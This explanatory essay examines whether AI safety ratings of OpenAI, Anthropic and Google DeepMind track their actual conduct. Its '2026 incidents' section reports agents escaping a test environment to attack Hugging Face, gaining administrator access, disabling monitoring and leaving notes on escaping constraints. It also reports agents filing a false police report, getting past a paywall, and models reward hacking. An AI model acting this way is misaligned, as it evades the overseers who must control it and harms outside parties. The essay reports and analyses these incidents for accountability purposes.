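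The two smaller studies in the table also have two researchers in common, and all the raters depend heavily on what companies publish. A company that explains its work well can therefore rise in several ratings at once, even if its safeguards are no better than a rival's. Anthropic's repeated first place is strong evidence that it publishes more detailed commitments and information, but weaker evidence that its models are safer.

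Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, has ties to SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute, which both ranked Anthropic first. There is no evidence that he influenced a score. Stein-Perlman, who described AI Lab Watch as unfunded when he launched it, also ranked Anthropic first, so the result does not depend on raters with ties to Tallinn.

SaferAI discloses that it helped write G42's framework, which is a more direct conflict of interest. A rater that advises a company can steer it towards the rater's own checklist, even if the scoring is honest. SaferAI would have a serious problem if it started advising OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind while still ranking them.

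Readers can easily mistake related ratings for independent confirmation. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) presented its own index and SaferAI's ratings in the same newsletter, and TIME covered them together.

### Disputes over whether companies kept their promises

The most detailed public dispute about whether OpenAI followed its framework concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* (2026) says the company treated the model as High in biology but not in AI self-improvement. It was also the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from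 deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

OpenAI replied that a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy, based on tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. But OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test for autonomy and was relying on indirect ones. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

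The two sides also disagree about what the framework means. OpenAI called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the intent in the system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose founder sits on the AI Safety Index panel, thought the wording was clear. Stein-Perlman's 2025 reading is closer to the Midas Project's because he thought cyber capabilities were the only clear trigger for safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI's reading is possible because the framework mentions long-range autonomy as a reason to report on such safeguards. But OpenAI published its clarification with the model whose release depended on it, so the clarification is weak evidence of what the promise originally meant.

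California's SB 53 was already in force, and OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The state Attorney General's office told Nolan it could not confirm or deny an investigation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) had warned that the law includes no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's own suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute fits that warning, because it began with a watchdog's reading of public documents, which were not enough to settle it.

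Anthropic avoided a similar dispute in May 2025 by dropping its commitments on insider threats shortly before it released Claude 4. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 lets companies change their safety plans as needed, provided they don't violate or lie about them. By that standard, a late change like Anthropic's could be legal even though it leaves the public with less protection than the company had promised.

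It is harder to tell whether Google DeepMind broke its framework when it released Gemini 2.5 without sharing safety information, because Campos found few firm commitments in its policies. A simple count of broken promises would therefore favour companies that promise little or change their promises before breaking them. The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex does not show that OpenAI follows its framework less faithfully than Google DeepMind does.

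### The 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later.

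The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI that November. He alleges that the company missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about its controls. He also alleges that agents gained administrator access to critical systems inside OpenAI, and that the company admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state attorneys general's *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) had already cited reports that one agent left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how to get free of OpenAI's constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests.

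OpenAI acknowledges the attack, but no court has yet tested the wider allegations. In the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), a company spokesperson said the suit singled out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI says it has since published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

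Anthropic's agents were involved in incidents too. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with four examples. OpenAI's agents allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library and allegedly accessed an Australian government health database. Anthropic's agents allegedly sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and allegedly got past a paywall to reach vote count data in Georgia. None of the examples involves Google, so they provide much less information about Google DeepMind.

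These incidents don't refute the ratings that put Anthropic and OpenAI at the top, because the available counts are not comparable. A company that runs more tests with more capable agents has more chances to lose control of one. Nobody can tell whether 80 incidents is unusually high without figures from Anthropic and Google that use the same definition and account for how much testing each company does.

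Companies that look harder for incidents will also find more of them, and companies that report them will look worse. Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's own October disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Publishing this would improve OpenAI's score in a transparency rating but worsen its record in a count of incidents. Legal attention is uneven too. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that Bonta said in September his office was examining both OpenAI and Anthropic, but he sued only OpenAI in November. That could reflect worse conduct at OpenAI or the prominence of the Hugging Face attack.

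The frameworks were also only partly designed for this kind of failure. For High models, OpenAI's framework mainly requires safeguards before release, and according to Bonta, the company deliberately omits or removes safeguards while experimenting with its models. OpenAI could therefore have followed much of its framework and still lost control of agents during a test. This serious gap is hard to see from SaferAI's overall score of 33%.

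The AI Safety Index came closer to identifying the problem, since its reviewers had already criticised OpenAI's outside tests for happening too late. Yet they also ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment. The grade reflected the range of OpenAI's testing, not whether OpenAI could run those tests safely.

Direct tests of models produce different rankings. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes 17 benchmarks that the AI safety company Gray Swan ran in late 2026. One covered reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to score well without really doing the task.

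| Test | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
| Giving in to hidden malicious instructions within 15 attacks | Not given | Close behind Google DeepMind | 2.3% (Gemini 4 Argon) |

Lower is better on both tests. OpenAI did best on one and Google DeepMind on the other, so neither SaferAI's nor AI Lab Watch's ranking predicts the results. The comparison on reward hacking is uneven because Gemini 3.8 Flash is not Google's most capable model. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself, but its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, so a repeat by an unconnected group would be useful. Results for released models are also weak evidence about experimental models without safeguards, like those involved in the Hugging Face attack.

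Safety culture may matter more than anything the ratings measure well. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports and resigned in the autumn of 2026, argued that people concerned about AI companies' carelessness should look beyond specific rules and laws to culture. The blogger thezvi, who quotes him in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thought OpenAI's cultural problems ran deeper than Anthropic's but found worrying attitudes at Anthropic too. These are one former employee's view and one commentator's impression, though Robinson was unusually well placed to compare OpenAI's reports with its practice. Culture makes up only 2.5% of SaferAI's total score, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its focus on documented practices may undervalue it.

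### The case for rating documents anyway

Raters who study documents can compare every company in the same way, without needing access that a company might grant to one rater and refuse another. They can also show exactly what has changed since an earlier version. An outsider who tried to rate conduct directly would depend on leaks, lawsuits and incidents that became public.

A written promise also gives outsiders something specific to enforce. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex only because the framework stated which safeguards a High model needed. The dispute dragged on because the wording was not precise enough. Stelling and colleagues find similar vagueness across the industry and conclude that today's frameworks may work better for companies' own planning than for helping outsiders hold them to account.

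That conclusion limits what SaferAI's scores can do, but it also explains why precision is worth scoring. If OpenAI rewrote its framework so that nobody could dispute when the misalignment safeguards applied, the next complaint would be much easier to judge. The Future of Life Institute goes further and calls stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice", naming OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It cites the contrast between executives' reassuring statements and their companies' commercial decisions and lobbying. Ratings of documents therefore work best alongside evidence about conduct, and cannot replace it.

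### Whether ratings change what companies do

There is little evidence that ratings have made companies safer. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. He pointed out that more than half of the companies answered the 2026 survey, after showing little or no interest at first. But Tegmark has an obvious incentive to believe this, and he named no change that a company had made. Answering a survey also takes little effort, and 2026 was the first year xAI did not answer.

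Ratings have had a clearer effect on disclosure. Companies published new information in their reports for the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, and Anthropic gave Stein-Perlman information that it had not previously made public. These disclosures help outsiders, but a company can make them without improving its safeguards.

No public evidence shows that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind rewrote part of its framework because of a score. Anthropic's newer commitments to outside review match what raters had asked for, but companies were also updating their frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. Against the raters' advice, all three companies weakened their promises to pause, and Google DeepMind removed the names of its internal councils. Some companies may also ignore a bad grade because they reject the standard behind it. Mistral, for example, told Axios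 that the AI Safety Index penalises companies that release their model weights.

OpenAI's next Preparedness Framework will be a better test of the ratings' influence, because raters have asked for specific changes, including measurable thresholds and a binding veto for the Safety Advisory Group. Even if OpenAI makes these changes, the Hugging Face attack and the lawsuits that followed may have influenced its decision more than any rating did.
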